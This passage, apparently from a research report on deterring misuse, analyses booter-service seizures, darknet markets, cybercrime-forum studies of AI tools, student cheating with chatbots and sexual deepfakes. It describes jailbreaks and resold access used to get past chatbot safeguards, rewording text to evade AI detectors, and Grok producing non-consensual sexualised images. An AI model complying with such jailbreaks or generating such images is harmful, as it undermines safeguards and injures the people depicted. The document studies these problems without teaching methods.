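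| Source of the attack counts | Before and after the first wave | Estimated effect, first wave | Estimated effect, second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | +27% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | −33% |
| Netscout, a network security firm (attack types typical of booters) | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | +3% |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | 0% |

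All four estimates for the first wave are statistically significant, but none of the estimates for the second wave are. The second wave may still have had some effect, since the AmpPot estimate is compatible with anything from a 58% fall to a 9% rise, though the other three sources show little or no fall.

The first wave's effect lasted six weeks at most. It may have been smaller than the table shows, because data from two of the four sources also show a significant dip at Christmas 2021, when police seized nothing. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

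Attacks recovered within weeks, but the revived sites never regained their visitors. New booters may explain the difference, since their visitors don't appear in the old sites' traffic figures. It may also be that the people who left weren't launching most of the attacks. For example, if a booter has 90 casual customers who each launch one attack a week and 10 heavy users who each launch 36, permanently losing all the casual customers would reduce its customers by 90% but its attacks by only 20%.

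If that is roughly what happened, counts of attacks understate how many people a police action stops. An AI provider that counts forbidden requests could likewise underestimate how many people it stops, because most of those requests may come from a few persistent accounts.

### Fake booters and careless customers

Before the first wave, the NCA set up fake booters. Anyone who registered saw a warning about the law, and police visited a few of them. The agency wanted customers to suspect that any new booter might be a trap. In March 2023, it announced that it had run the fake sites.

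The fake sites received 7,001 visits in the two months around the first wave. On 30 December 2022 they received 1,234, about a third as many as the seized and revived sites together. Visits soon dropped off, and the sites were mostly inactive after about a week. These numbers cover only people who visited the fake sites. The customers the NCA most wanted to influence, those who avoided a genuine booter because it might be fake, left no record.

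Customers took few precautions. The seized domains led to a police notice that logged each visitor's IP address. Only about 2% of visits came through a recognised proxy or VPN, which hide that address, and none came through Tor. By contrast, over 60% of transactions at one service for disguising Bitcoin payments came through anonymous connections.

Booter customers may not have thought anyone was looking for them, or they may not have known how to hide. The police could have identified many of them, and they probably greatly underestimated their risk of detection. Many people who misuse a chatbot through an account in their own name probably make the same mistake. Truthfully telling them how traceable they are can deter them, but the same message would mean little to a Tor user.

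Beliefs did change. In 2018 and 2019, users of Hack Forums mostly talked about how little skill and capacity the British police had. By 2023 some were discussing the fear of arrest, and few still claimed that booters were legal. Messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over the two months after the first wave. One operator told his channel that the income was risky and couldn't last, and another put his booter's source code up for sale.

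These comments come from a small number of people, and some of the discussion on Hack Forums began with posts by the NCA itself. The forum's users also seem to buy fewer attacks than they once did. Their growing caution is evidence that they came to see more risk, and it is consistent with the quick recovery in attacks if the heavy users were elsewhere.

### Letters to 75,000 customers

Police occasionally went after customers before 2026. In December 2016, forces in 13 countries arrested 34 people and cautioned 101 in an operation against booter users. In April 2026, police in 21 countries targeted customers on a far larger scale, sending more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to people they had identified as booter users, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). They also arrested four people, carried out 25 searches and took down 53 domains.

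Police had uncovered about 3 million accounts, so at most one account in 40 led to a warning. There was only about one arrest for every 19,000 warnings. But unlike a warning page, a letter from the police shows the recipient that they know who he is. The anonymous users discussed earlier, whom a provider can detect but not identify, never get such a message.

It will be hard to find out what the letters achieved. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, from the same month, reports that US agencies and the Dutch police launched search adverts alongside the seizures to deter people looking for booters. A fall in attacks could come from the adverts or the seizures instead of the letters. If police had sent the letters in random order over several months, they could have compared customers who had already received one with those who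 hadn't.

The U.S. Justice Department counts more than 100 seized domains and more than 11 defendants in four years, but acknowledges that booters have continued to proliferate. Greig (2026) reports in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* that U.S. authorities seized the NightmareStresser booter in September. They had already seized another of its domains in 2022, and by one estimate it had since come to serve more than 550,000 users.

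### Darknet drug markets

Police have also closed markets whose users hide much more carefully. Operation Onymous, an international action in November 2014, took down several darknet drug markets. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni found that the number of active dealers fell for about two months, with no lasting effect on trade. The operation may have frightened some dealers away, but it doesn't seem to have deterred many buyers. Consumption fell less than the number of dealers did, which suggests that the remaining dealers picked up much of the business.

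In 2015 a US court sentenced Ross Ulbricht, the founder of the first large darknet market, Silk Road, to life in prison. Isak Ladegaard found that revenue on drug markets appeared to rise after high-profile sentences, when it should have fallen if severe punishment deterred traders. News coverage may have advertised the markets, though the sentences may not have caused the rise.

Booter attacks, by contrast, fell for three weeks after a suspended sentence. Collier and colleagues take this difference as a sign that different things influence the two groups, and their account of the booter community suggests what those things might be. A teenager who thinks booters are legal learns from a conviction that running one is a crime, whereas a drug dealer who already uses Tor learns only how severe the punishment can be, and may think it won't happen to him.

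Operation Bayonet, in 2017, exploited traders' habit of moving to another market when one closed. After police shut the market AlphaBay, many of its users went to a rival called Hansa, unaware that the Dutch police already controlled it. Moving ordinarily protects offenders from the next raid, but in this case it exposed them to the police. The NCA's fake booters applied the same idea to less experienced people, mainly to warn them rather than to collect evidence.

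Crackdowns also change how people trade. Décary-Hétu and other colleagues analysed what forum users wrote after police actions on the dark web. Some said they had stopped, some that they had moved to other sites, and some that they had changed their practices. Such changes in practice, a form of restrictive deterrence, make people harder to catch the next time. The researchers judged the overall deterrent effect to be minor.

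### Fear, lost supply and lost trust

A seizure can reduce trade because the site is gone, because customers fear the police, or because they distrust whoever replaces it. If lost supply is the main cause, trade should recover when the sites return. This fits much of what happened after the 2018 seizures, when growth resumed with the return of one large booter. Lost supply could also explain the Webstresser case, where several smaller booters vanished at the same time, probably because they had been reselling Webstresser's attacks.

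Fear should also affect customers whose own booter is still running. There is some sign of this in 2022. Two booters that accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves, and after the first they grew no faster than before, although half of their competitors had just gone offline. Some customers of the closed booters must have given up, at least for a while, or chosen small new sites. In 2018 the survivor had gained a lot of business, so perhaps customers in 2022 were more nervous, or had more small booters to choose from.

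Distrust is the most likely reason the revived booters had so few visitors. A customer who found one had to open a new account with an operator who had just lost his site to the FBI, and had to wonder whether the new site was a police trap. But about three-quarters of the visitors to seized domains visited only one of them, so many customers may have known of no other booter and never learned the new address. The traffic figures can't distinguish this possible friction from distrust.

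The closure of the booter section on Hack Forums is the most interesting case for comparing the effect of added effort with that of fear. The forum's owner closed the section after a phone call from an FBI agent, with no police seizure that day, and attacks stayed below the forecast for longer than after any seizure. This suggests that making booters harder to find can reduce attacks as much as closing them. However, police arrested booter customers in December 2016, in the sixth week of that period, which may have prolonged the fall.

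### Why repeated actions weaken or add up

Operators learn from being raided. After the first wave of seizures, the typical revived booter was online 8 hours after its operator registered a new domain. For the nine booters that the FBI seized twice, it typically took 1 hour in the second wave. Operators also relied less on American companies, which US courts can reach. In the first wave, 88% of the domains had a US registration, compared with 69% in the second. The operators who gave up easily had already left, so the second wave hit a more determined group.

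Customers learn from seizures too. Someone who has twice lost his booter to a seizure without hearing from the police has good reason to conclude that seizures are an inconvenience and not a threat to him. Crackdowns on drunk driving lose their effect in the same way, and this learning may be part of the reason the second wave had so little effect.

Other effects can build up. A customer who gets away with an attack may see less risk in it, but he won't conclude that attacks are legal, so learning the law may affect him for longer than a fear of being caught. Operators can buy a new domain in minutes, but getting back into search results or regaining access to PayPal is harder. Each of these losses makes the next seizure more disruptive, because customers have fewer ways to find the new address.

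## What cybercrime forums and attack records show about AI tools

On cybercrime forums, researchers can read what people say when they try to misuse AI, rather than infer it from studies of burglars or booter customers. Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas, who had measured the effects of the booter seizures, worked with Jack Hughes on *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). They searched a Cambridge database of more than 100 million forum and chat posts for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means asking a chatbot for software in plain language without paying much attention to the code. The search found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They later extended it to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290.

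The researchers chose 3,203 of the earlier threads for close reading. They drew 600 at random, half of them spread across topics, and had a small AI model pick the other 2,603 as relevant to vibe coding. The AI-picked threads were longer and more to the point, but on their own they would have been badly misleading, because other uses were far more common in the random threads. We therefore can't use the 3,203 threads to estimate what share of forum users did any particular thing, but they are better evidence of what users wanted, tried and complained about.

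### Skilled users gained more than beginners

From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots without safeguards, supposedly built for crime. WormGPT was the best known. Many forum users asked for free access and speculated about how such tools would change hacking, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had used them successfully. The apparent developers of one product withdrew it and admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". (The researchers reworded all forum quotations to keep the writers from being traced.) Hughes and colleagues cite two smaller studies consistent with this finding. Benoît Dupont and colleagues read 160 threads and found very little successful use of custom-made criminal chatbots. Zilong Lin and colleagues examined 212 illicit AI services in 2023 and found that they relied on only eight systems. This is a bottleneck similar to the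 one spammers faced when only a few banks handled their payments.

Mainstream chatbots helped people who could already program. One user had tried ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most of these stories were about day jobs and hobbies. Beginners gained little, because someone who doesn't understand code can't tell which part is broken or what to ask the chatbot to fix. They also had less need for help, since the forums already offered ready-made attack scripts, often for free. When one user posted a recipe for disguising malware with AI, another mocked the result as easy work for a threat analyst.

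So AI mostly made work easier for skilled users and hardly expanded what beginners could do. Forum posts are imperfect evidence for this because sellers exaggerate and, as one forum user pointed out in 2023, people who have found something profitable have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would have produced a trade in tools and tutorials, as earlier ones did, and they found no such trade in serious AI-based malware. Their argument is reasonable for open forums but weaker for invitation-only groups, which the database doesn't cover, and it provides no evidence about state-backed teams.

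AI made more difference to schemes that earn a little money from each of many attempts. Forum users filled spam websites with generated text to earn advertising income, ran social media bots, and added fake pictures and voices to romance scams. They still had to do a lot of editing by hand. AI also reduced the rewards (B in the formula for net value). Website operators blamed Google's AI summaries for taking their visitors, and some romance scammers thought their potential victims now preferred to talk to chatbots. Some misuse may therefore become less attractive for reasons unrelated to fear, effort or capability.

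### Safeguards and the move to offline models

Early on, forum users often reported success with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. After late 2024, users complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Discussion shifted to offline, open-weight models, which no company can update after someone has downloaded them. But users found these models slower, more demanding of their computers and much less useful.

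Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical of the AI industry, call this compelling evidence that safeguards work. They claim that the extra cost safeguards impose keeps many forms of misuse from growing into a large business, though they don't think safeguards stop a determined attacker.

If safeguards hinder big operations most, it is because they make methods unreliable. A business whose methods stop working every few days has to keep rebuilding them and can't promise customers a reliable service. The effort of finding a jailbreak doesn't explain the difference, because a big operation spreads it over more requests. Suppose a jailbreak takes 20 units of effort to find, in the same arbitrary units as before, and lasts a week. That works out to 10 units per request for someone who makes two forbidden requests that week, and a hundredth of a unit for someone who makes 2,000. Based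 on effort alone, the casual misuser should give up first.

The complaints are good evidence that misusing the tools became harder, but nobody counted how many people gave up because of it. Some people may have lost interest because the tools disappointed them. The safeguards displaced others to offline models, and how much this hindered them depends on how much worse those models are.

### Resold accounts and the silence about arrest

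Forum users actively trade accounts on the main chatbot services, and some ask for help replacing accounts that a provider has banned. There was similar demand for replacement social media accounts in earlier years. Bans are only part of the reason for the trade. Many users hit their usage limits and want cheaper premium access, so the amount of trade is a poor measure of how many people providers ban.

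Sellers who cheat make a banned account more expensive to replace. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams in 2026, many of which offered access to Claude that the seller didn't have. If a replacement costs 20 and one seller in three takes the money and sends nothing, a buyer pays an average of 30 for a working account. A resold account may also carry somebody else's name and payment details, so even a police referral may not lead to the person using it.

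The study touches on fear of the police only twice, in passing. Hughes and colleagues report no count of posts about chat logs or arrest, and neither is among their themes. An early 2023 advert for a criminal chatbot promised that customers could break the law without being traced, which suggests the seller thought some buyers cared about that. The researchers also note, as they say forum users did, that police could monitor people through chatbots. They had expected some users to develop habits for keeping their requests from being flagged to the police, but they describe none in their results.

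This absence is weak evidence that users are unafraid. The researchers studied adoption, skills and money, and their search terms included nothing about police or arrest. Anyone who had stopped using AI out of fear would have had little reason to post. Still, users complained at length about refusals, usage limits, bad code and falling income, so the researchers would probably have noticed if arrest had been an everyday worry. Forum users do sometimes discuss arrest openly, as some booter users on Hack Forums were doing by 2023, after years of police action against people like them.

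Detection clearly mattered to users who ran social media bots or spam websites. They discussed how to avoid losing accounts or search rankings, and accepted slower growth and more manual work to protect them. This is restrictive deterrence, except that the penalty is a ban rather than prison. These users had spent months building accounts that earned money, so losing one hurt them far more than losing a new chatbot account would.

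### The price of an illicit picture

In 2023 one forum user offered to turn any woman's photograph into a fake nude for $1, or 90 photographs for $75. Hughes and colleagues see services like this as a sign that safeguards had some effect, since few people would pay for a picture that a free mainstream tool would make. They suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well some safeguards work.

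If safeguards improve, a seller needs more skill and time for each picture, so the price should rise. If a popular tool starts producing such pictures for anyone, as Grok did after an update in early 2026, the price should fall towards zero. Price data would be inexpensive to collect and would not depend on providers' records or abusers' willingness to talk.

Prices can also rise because demand grows, so researchers would need to track sales too. A price rise suggests that the pictures have become harder to make if sales fall, but that there are more customers if sales grow. Better open-weight models could push the price down even if every company's safeguards stayed the same. A seller who fears arrest will also want more money for taking the risk, so the price reflects both that fear and how hard the pictures are to make. Comparing it with what the same sellers charge for lawful image editing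 would control for changes in computing costs, but not for fear of arrest.

This is only a proposal so far, because the study gives a single price list and no later prices. A dollar is also very little, so for someone who already used the forum, the main obstacle was probably trusting the seller. Most people who make sexual deepfakes may never visit such a forum. One man Flynn and colleagues interviewed found a website through Google, and a study of hacking forums would miss him.

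### What changed in the first half of 2026

In January 2026, forum users began using Claude for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as the software industry did. The number of threads in the sample grew by 79% in seven months, although some of the growth may reflect general talk about AI or changes in what the database collected. The researchers read 575 threads closely for the update.

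People mostly used Claude to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, not attack tools. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and complaints about hard-to-maintain code became much more common. Many users announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Others reported falling prices for software work, and in a typical thread about money, users mentioned supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual jobs. AI had made coding easier for all of them, so few gained an advantage from it.

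Users were still looking for jailbreaks, but the methods had become increasingly elaborate, which suggests that the companies were making progress. Some users had started to use agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, mainly for dull administrative work and running bots.

Hughes and colleagues had described two possible futures. In one, a single person could run a largely automated "crime gang in a box". In the other, criminals would use AI for some coding and administration, but their business would stay much the same. Activity on the forums up to July 2026 matched the second more closely, and the researchers' main advice to governments and industry was "don't panic".

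### Whether attacks jumped when ChatGPT appeared

Luu and Samuel (2025) reached a more alarming conclusion in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*. They used an interrupted time series, as the booter studies did, with the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as the event. Their two datasets were 464 million reports of malicious IP addresses from January 2022 to October 2023 and about 281,000 reports of cryptocurrency scams from January 2021 to October 2023.

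Weekly reports of malicious addresses jumped by an estimated 1.12 million (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.61 million). I estimate from the published model that this put them about a quarter above the earlier trend.

 

Scam reports rose at once by about 720 a week, and then by roughly ten more with each week that passed.

The jump in malicious addresses may not have lasted. The model gives the number of extra weekly reports as:

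extra reports = 1,120,000 − 16,670 × weeks since the release

At 16,670 fewer reports each week, the decline removes 70% of the 1.12 million jump after 47 weeks, near the end of the data, leaving about 340,000 extra reports a week. Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial because they compare a single week's drop with the whole jump. The estimate of the decline is also imprecise. Its confidence interval includes both no decline and one fast enough to erase the whole jump within eight months.

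The timing makes it hard to attribute the initial jump to ChatGPT. Criminals would have had to increase reported malicious traffic by a quarter almost as soon as the chatbot appeared, but forum threads about jailbreaks and resold OpenAI credit increased only some months later. The reports don't record whether an attacker used AI. Companies can also connect their security systems to the reporting site, so a few large new contributors could raise the count even if attacks didn't increase. Luu and Samuel got similar results with a second statistical model, and the rise in scam reports remained after they adjusted for the price of Bitcoin. But they had no comparison group that ChatGPT couldn't have affected, so the timing could be a coincidence, as in the booter studies. The forum study is better evidence of what criminals were doing with AI in that period, and it gives little support for a sudden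 surge.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a November 2026 blog post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were using frameworks that let an AI model find and exploit weaknesses with little human help. Security professionals had originally built these frameworks to test their clients' defences. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), NCSC officials said that attackers could now work quickly, persistently and at low cost by combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to AI models that software can use directly.

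Much of this is compatible with the forum study. The forum data stop in July, and the rise began in September. On 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes that summer. The two sources also cover different people. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the framework now getting the most attention (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Skilled forum users had said something similar, that AI saved them time.

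The reported dates don't fully agree. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the large number of newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks back to September. The NCSC may have needed time to connect the incidents, or the earlier statement may have concerned new vulnerabilities while attackers were exploiting old ones. News accounts of the NCSC's warning give no figure for the rise.

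A Reuters survey of 16 security firms found 30% to 100% more breaches, according to Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026). Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) describes how the Israeli company Sygnia reached its limit when a client reported a breach on 29 October. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies benefit from making small experiments with AI look like a major threat. That incentive casts more doubt on AI as the explanation than on the rise itself, since a company that turns away paying clients is probably short of staff.

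The sources conflict more seriously over beginners. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. If attacks with such basic instructions are common, the frameworks now supply much of the knowledge that beginners on the forums lacked. But this is one case, and the attacker may have been an expert who saw no need to write more.

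The sources also disagree about how much safeguards still hold attackers back. Forum users described offline models as a poor substitute, while the NCSC calls the open models that attackers use cheap and capable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

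As the gap between downloadable and commercial models narrows, the same safeguards on commercial services prevent less misuse. In the earlier example, a provider that halved a misuser's chance of success reduced the value of its service to him from 40 to 10. Suppose friction still reduces the value of a downloaded model to him by 30, and his risk of detection is 0.01. If the model succeeds 40% of the time, it is worth only 8 to him, so he stays with the commercial service. If it succeeds 55% of the time, it is worth 23 and he switches.

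Attackers might choose open models or resold access because they are cheap, because they refuse less or because they make the attacker harder to identify. The NCSC emphasized speed and cost, and Loui said the safeguards on older open models were easy to overcome. Neither mentioned fear of arrest. The NCSC also found the attacks easy to detect, so these attackers don't seem to mind if a victim notices them, though they may still care a great deal about being identified. An AI provider has some chance of identifying them when they use resold access, because their requests still reach its servers, but not when they run an open-weight model themselves.

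## Surveys and experiments with ordinary users of generative AI

Besides forum users, researchers have studied students who cheat with chatbots, people who earn money from online content and people who make sexual deepfakes. Students are the easiest to reach, so we know most about them. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay usually breaks the university's rules rather than the AI provider's, so many of these students aren't misusers in the strict sense. Fear of being caught should matter more to them than to someone with a throwaway account, because the university knows their names and can fail or expel them.

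### What predicts cheating with AI

*AI's learning paradox* (Theoharakis, Mylonopoulos and Papadopoulou, 2025) surveyed 226 graduate business students in the UK between April and July 2024. The students reported their own misconduct with AI, such as failing to disclose AI-written text or rewording it to get past a detector. They also rated how clear their university's AI rules were and how well the university enforced them. Other questions measured moral disengagement, a readiness to accept excuses for doing wrong.

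The table shows how strongly some of these factors predicted admitted misconduct with the others held constant. A coefficient of 0.38 means a student one standard deviation above average on that factor scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on misconduct.

| Factor | Coefficient | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual use of AI | 0.38 | Yes |
| Moral disengagement | 0.19 | Yes |
| Past cheating without AI | 0.19 | Yes |
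| Belief that the university enforces its AI rules | −0.09 | Yes |
| Belief that the rules are clear | −0.03 | No |

Enforcement had a simple correlation of −0.31 with misconduct, but its effect in the table is only −0.09. The effect is smaller there because students who saw strong enforcement also used AI less habitually and were less ready to excuse cheating. The −0.09 figure understates the effect if enforcement keeps people from forming the habit, and overstates it if students concluded that enforcement was weak because they had gotten away with cheating.

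The effect of enforcement also varied widely between students. In the published model, enforcement made almost no difference to students who scored one standard deviation below average on moral disengagement, but its coefficient was about −0.31 for those one standard deviation above average. This makes sense, because students who wouldn't cheat anyway don't need to be deterred. Clear rules helped only when students also believed that the university enforced them.

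Rewording AI text to avoid detection counts as misconduct in this survey. A student who cheats less often for fear of being caught, but disguises it more carefully, might therefore get the same score as before, which would hide some restrictive deterrence.

Goyal, Chauhan and Motiwalla (2026), in *Examining business students' intentions to misuse ChatGPT*, measured the certainty and severity of penalties separately among 413 Indian business students who had already used ChatGPT for assignments. Students had less intention to misuse it if they expected heavier formal penalties, felt sure they would be ashamed, or had stronger moral beliefs against misuse. Excuses mattered more than all the deterrence factors. The study does not report that the certainty of formal penalties lowered intention. This pattern is the reverse of the usual finding about crime, in which certainty deters more than severity.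 Perhaps most students thought detection unlikely, so their answers varied too little to show an effect.

Other surveys conflict on whether conscience or perceived risk limits students' use of ChatGPT. In a study of 468 undergraduates in *Chat or Cheat*, students who took academic dishonesty seriously used ChatGPT less, but only because they thought it riskier. The risks included penalties, wrong answers and becoming too dependent on the tool, so part of the effect comes from worries about the tool's limits. Tandoc, Seet and colleagues, in *How to prompt ethical use*, surveyed 540 students in Singapore and found that other people's approval, a sense of control and the expected results predicted whether students intended to use ChatGPT for graded work.

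Some students may not think they are breaking a rule. *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites an Australian survey in which more than a third of students had used a chatbot to help with assessed work, and many did not see that as a breach. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) found that students at a selective US college intended to use AI less under stricter policies, but that gaps in their knowledge of the rules might weaken the effect.

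### Why admitted cheating is a poor measure

People who fear punishment have reason both to stop cheating and to hide it. In a list experiment, researchers ask one group how many of several harmless things they have done, and give a second group the same list with cheating added. Nobody has to reveal which items apply to them. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.24, researchers would estimate that about 24% of the second group cheated.

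Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used an indirect method of questioning with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that many concealed cheating with AI when asked directly. *Research*, an article in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, gives the rates as 9.6% by direct questioning and 23.7% by the indirect method.

Concealment on that scale can make fear look like a deterrent when it isn't. Suppose 24% of students cheat whether or not they fear punishment. If half of the unafraid cheaters admit it but only a quarter of the fearful ones do, a survey will show cheating rates of 12% among unafraid students and 6% among fearful ones, so fear will seem to have halved cheating even though it prevented none.

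### Experiments that observed what people did

Only a few studies varied the threat or the effort and then examined people's work. In *Can Humans Detect AI*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces with access to a chatbot. Twelve of them read a warning that an AI detection tool would analyse their writing. The warning hardly changed how much they copied. On a scale where 1 means the whole text was copied word for word from the chatbot, the warned writers averaged 0.953 and the others 0.978.

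This experiment tested detection without a penalty, since no rule forbade using the chatbot and nothing happened to anyone the tool caught. In the formula for net value, S was close to zero, so raising p should have had little effect. Tabach also showed 251 judges pairs of texts and asked which text in each pair looked more human. They chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time. His significance test treats all 1,999 choices as independent, but they concern only 41 texts, so the warned group may have happened to include a few people whose writing looks more human anyway.

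Tabach cites two older studies of real coursework and software that detects copied text. At the University of Botswana, warning students about the software reduced plagiarism from 20.5% to 16.2%. Among medical students elsewhere, plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% across successive year groups after both software and penalties were introduced. The larger drop suggests that detection works much better when students also face penalties, although the two groups of students differed in other ways and neither study involved generative AI.

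The best study for comparing fear of being caught with simply making misuse harder is *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). It estimated that about 30% of online workers used a chatbot when asked to summarise a text. Asking workers not to use one and also making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Neither measure announced a penalty, though workers might have feared losing the payment. The obstacle was tiny, since anyone could have retyped the chatbot's answer. But people who cheat to save a few minutes may stop when cheating no longer saves time.

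Students who continue despite the risk often become more careful, a response called restrictive deterrence. Research cited in *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026) found that students paraphrase AI text or change its tone, and put more effort into this when they think an instructor is strict. Disguising an essay takes time, which makes misuse somewhat less convenient.

### Detectors that accuse the wrong people

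AI detectors make many mistakes. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a test of 14 detection tools by Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which every tool was less than 80% accurate and some wrongly flagged up to half of human-written texts. The review also reports that false accusations fall disproportionately on non-native English writers.

Missed cases weaken deterrence in an obvious way, but false accusations weaken it too. A student who may face an accusation either way gains less safety by staying honest. The threat depends on the difference:

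deterrent threat = (chance of a penalty if guilty − chance of a penalty if innocent) × penalty

With a hypothetical penalty of 200, if a system punishes 70% of cheats and 10% of honest students, cheating raises a student's expected penalty by 120. If the system punishes 40% of honest students, cheating raises it by only 60, even though the system catches just as many cheats. A university that knows its detector is unreliable may also decline to act on the results, and students will eventually notice.

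Some detection errors could encourage heavier cheating. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026) reports that the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 sample essays through the detection service Turnitin, which tended to overstate minor use of AI and may have understated heavy use. A student who learns this and has already let a chatbot polish one paragraph has less reason to write the rest himself.

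We don't know how many students believe that detectors work. UK surveys cited in the same review found that women worry more than men about false accusations, so at least some students take the tools seriously. But fear of a false accusation differs from fear of being caught, and may lead an honest student to avoid even permitted uses.

### Content creators and employees

People who earn money from online content usually risk losing their audience if they misuse AI. *Exploring the Drivers of Content Entrepreneurs' Compliance with Generative AI Policies* (2025) combined interviews with seven creators in China and a survey of 167. Survey respondents reported how certain, severe and swift they thought penalties for abusing AI would be, whether their peers followed the rules, and whether they intended to follow them.

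All four beliefs predicted intention, with coefficients of 0.231 for certainty, 0.197 for swiftness, 0.175 for social norms and 0.151 for severity. The order matches the usual ranking of certainty above severity, but with so few people the differences could easily be due to chance.

Certainty mattered most to creators who thought their peers broke the rules:

effect of certainty = 0.231 − 0.202 × social norm

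The effect of certainty is only 0.03 for a creator who sees compliance around him one standard deviation above the average, but 0.43 for one who sees it one standard deviation below. One interviewee envied the traffic that deceptive AI-made product recommendations attracted and wanted to post them too, until the platform cracked down. Creators who talked more with their peers also thought penalties were swifter and more certain, so news of a ban may spread easily among them.

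The survey model left out moral beliefs, financial gain and excuses, all of which the interviewees had raised. One stated reason for leaving them out is that sanctions may lose their effect in a model that includes excuses and gain. That is a good reason to include them, because without them we can't tell whether creators who fear penalties are also more scrupulous or have less to gain.

Stated intention is a weak measure of behavior because creators can easily say they will obey a rule, even if obeying it may lose them thousands of views. People also answer questionnaires calmly, with no deadline or tempting offer in front of them, and try to make their answers consistent. In this survey, respondents had to send screenshots of their accounts to prove that they were creators, which may have made them reluctant to say that they planned to break the platform's rules.

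Research on employees mostly concerns older technology, and its results conflict. According to the creator study's review, Detmar Straub found that both the certainty and the severity of sanctions reduced computer abuse at work. Li, Zhang and Sarathy found that detection affected employees' intention to comply with internet rules but severity did not, and Herath and Rao found that severe penalties lowered intended compliance. Perhaps the closest case to unapproved chatbots is shadow IT, which is software that employees use without their employer's permission. In one survey, neither the certainty nor the severity of sanctions predicted people's intention to use it. Many employees probably use such tools to get their work done, and may expect their manager to be pleased with the result.

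### People who make sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are much more harmful than a dishonest essay, but many people who make them also seem to be ordinary users. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* reports a representative survey of 1,314 American teenagers. Nearly one in five had made sexual AI images or knew someone who had. The share who had made one themselves must be smaller, perhaps much smaller, because a whole class can know the same maker.

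The ten makers Flynn and colleagues interviewed in Australia were older, with an average age of 37. Their motives were curiosity, revenge and the approval of friends. One described a "God like buzz" from finding out what they could create. Another, who had circulated fake images of a former partner, knew he might cause harm but felt "out of control" with anger.

A distant penalty is unlikely to do much to deter someone who is angry. One workplace study in the creator review found that anger made people expect weaker social penalties for misusing computers.

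There is little evidence on whether people who make deepfakes know the law or expect to be caught. Flynn's team asked the ten participants whether they knew that police could charge them, but the published paper covers only the abuse and its motives. In a British survey commissioned by the police, one in four people saw no problem with making or sharing sexual deepfakes, according to Protothema's *The normalization of digital sexism* (2025). The technology news site DIGIT reports that those who thought this was both morally and legally acceptable were more likely to be men under 45. People who believe that deepfakes are legal have no reason to fear the police, however good the police are at detecting them.

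Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed about 16,000 people in ten countries. Some admitted making or sharing such images even in countries with specific laws against it, and the researchers concluded that the laws were inadequate to deter them. The conclusion goes too far if it means that the laws deterred nobody, because a survey at one point in time can't show how many more people would have made or shared the images without the laws.

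Behaviour on the social network X suggests that many people who misuse generative AI aren't trying to hide it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined about 50,000 conversations in which the chatbot Grok generated images. About 1,500 (3%) produced a sexualised image of someone without their consent, and such images appeared throughout the study period. People often make these requests by tagging Grok in a post that others can read. They may feel protected by a pseudonym, or they may not think they are doing anything forbidden. Many asked for small changes: 60% of the requests were for more revealing clothing and 42% for less clothing or more nudity, with some asking for both.

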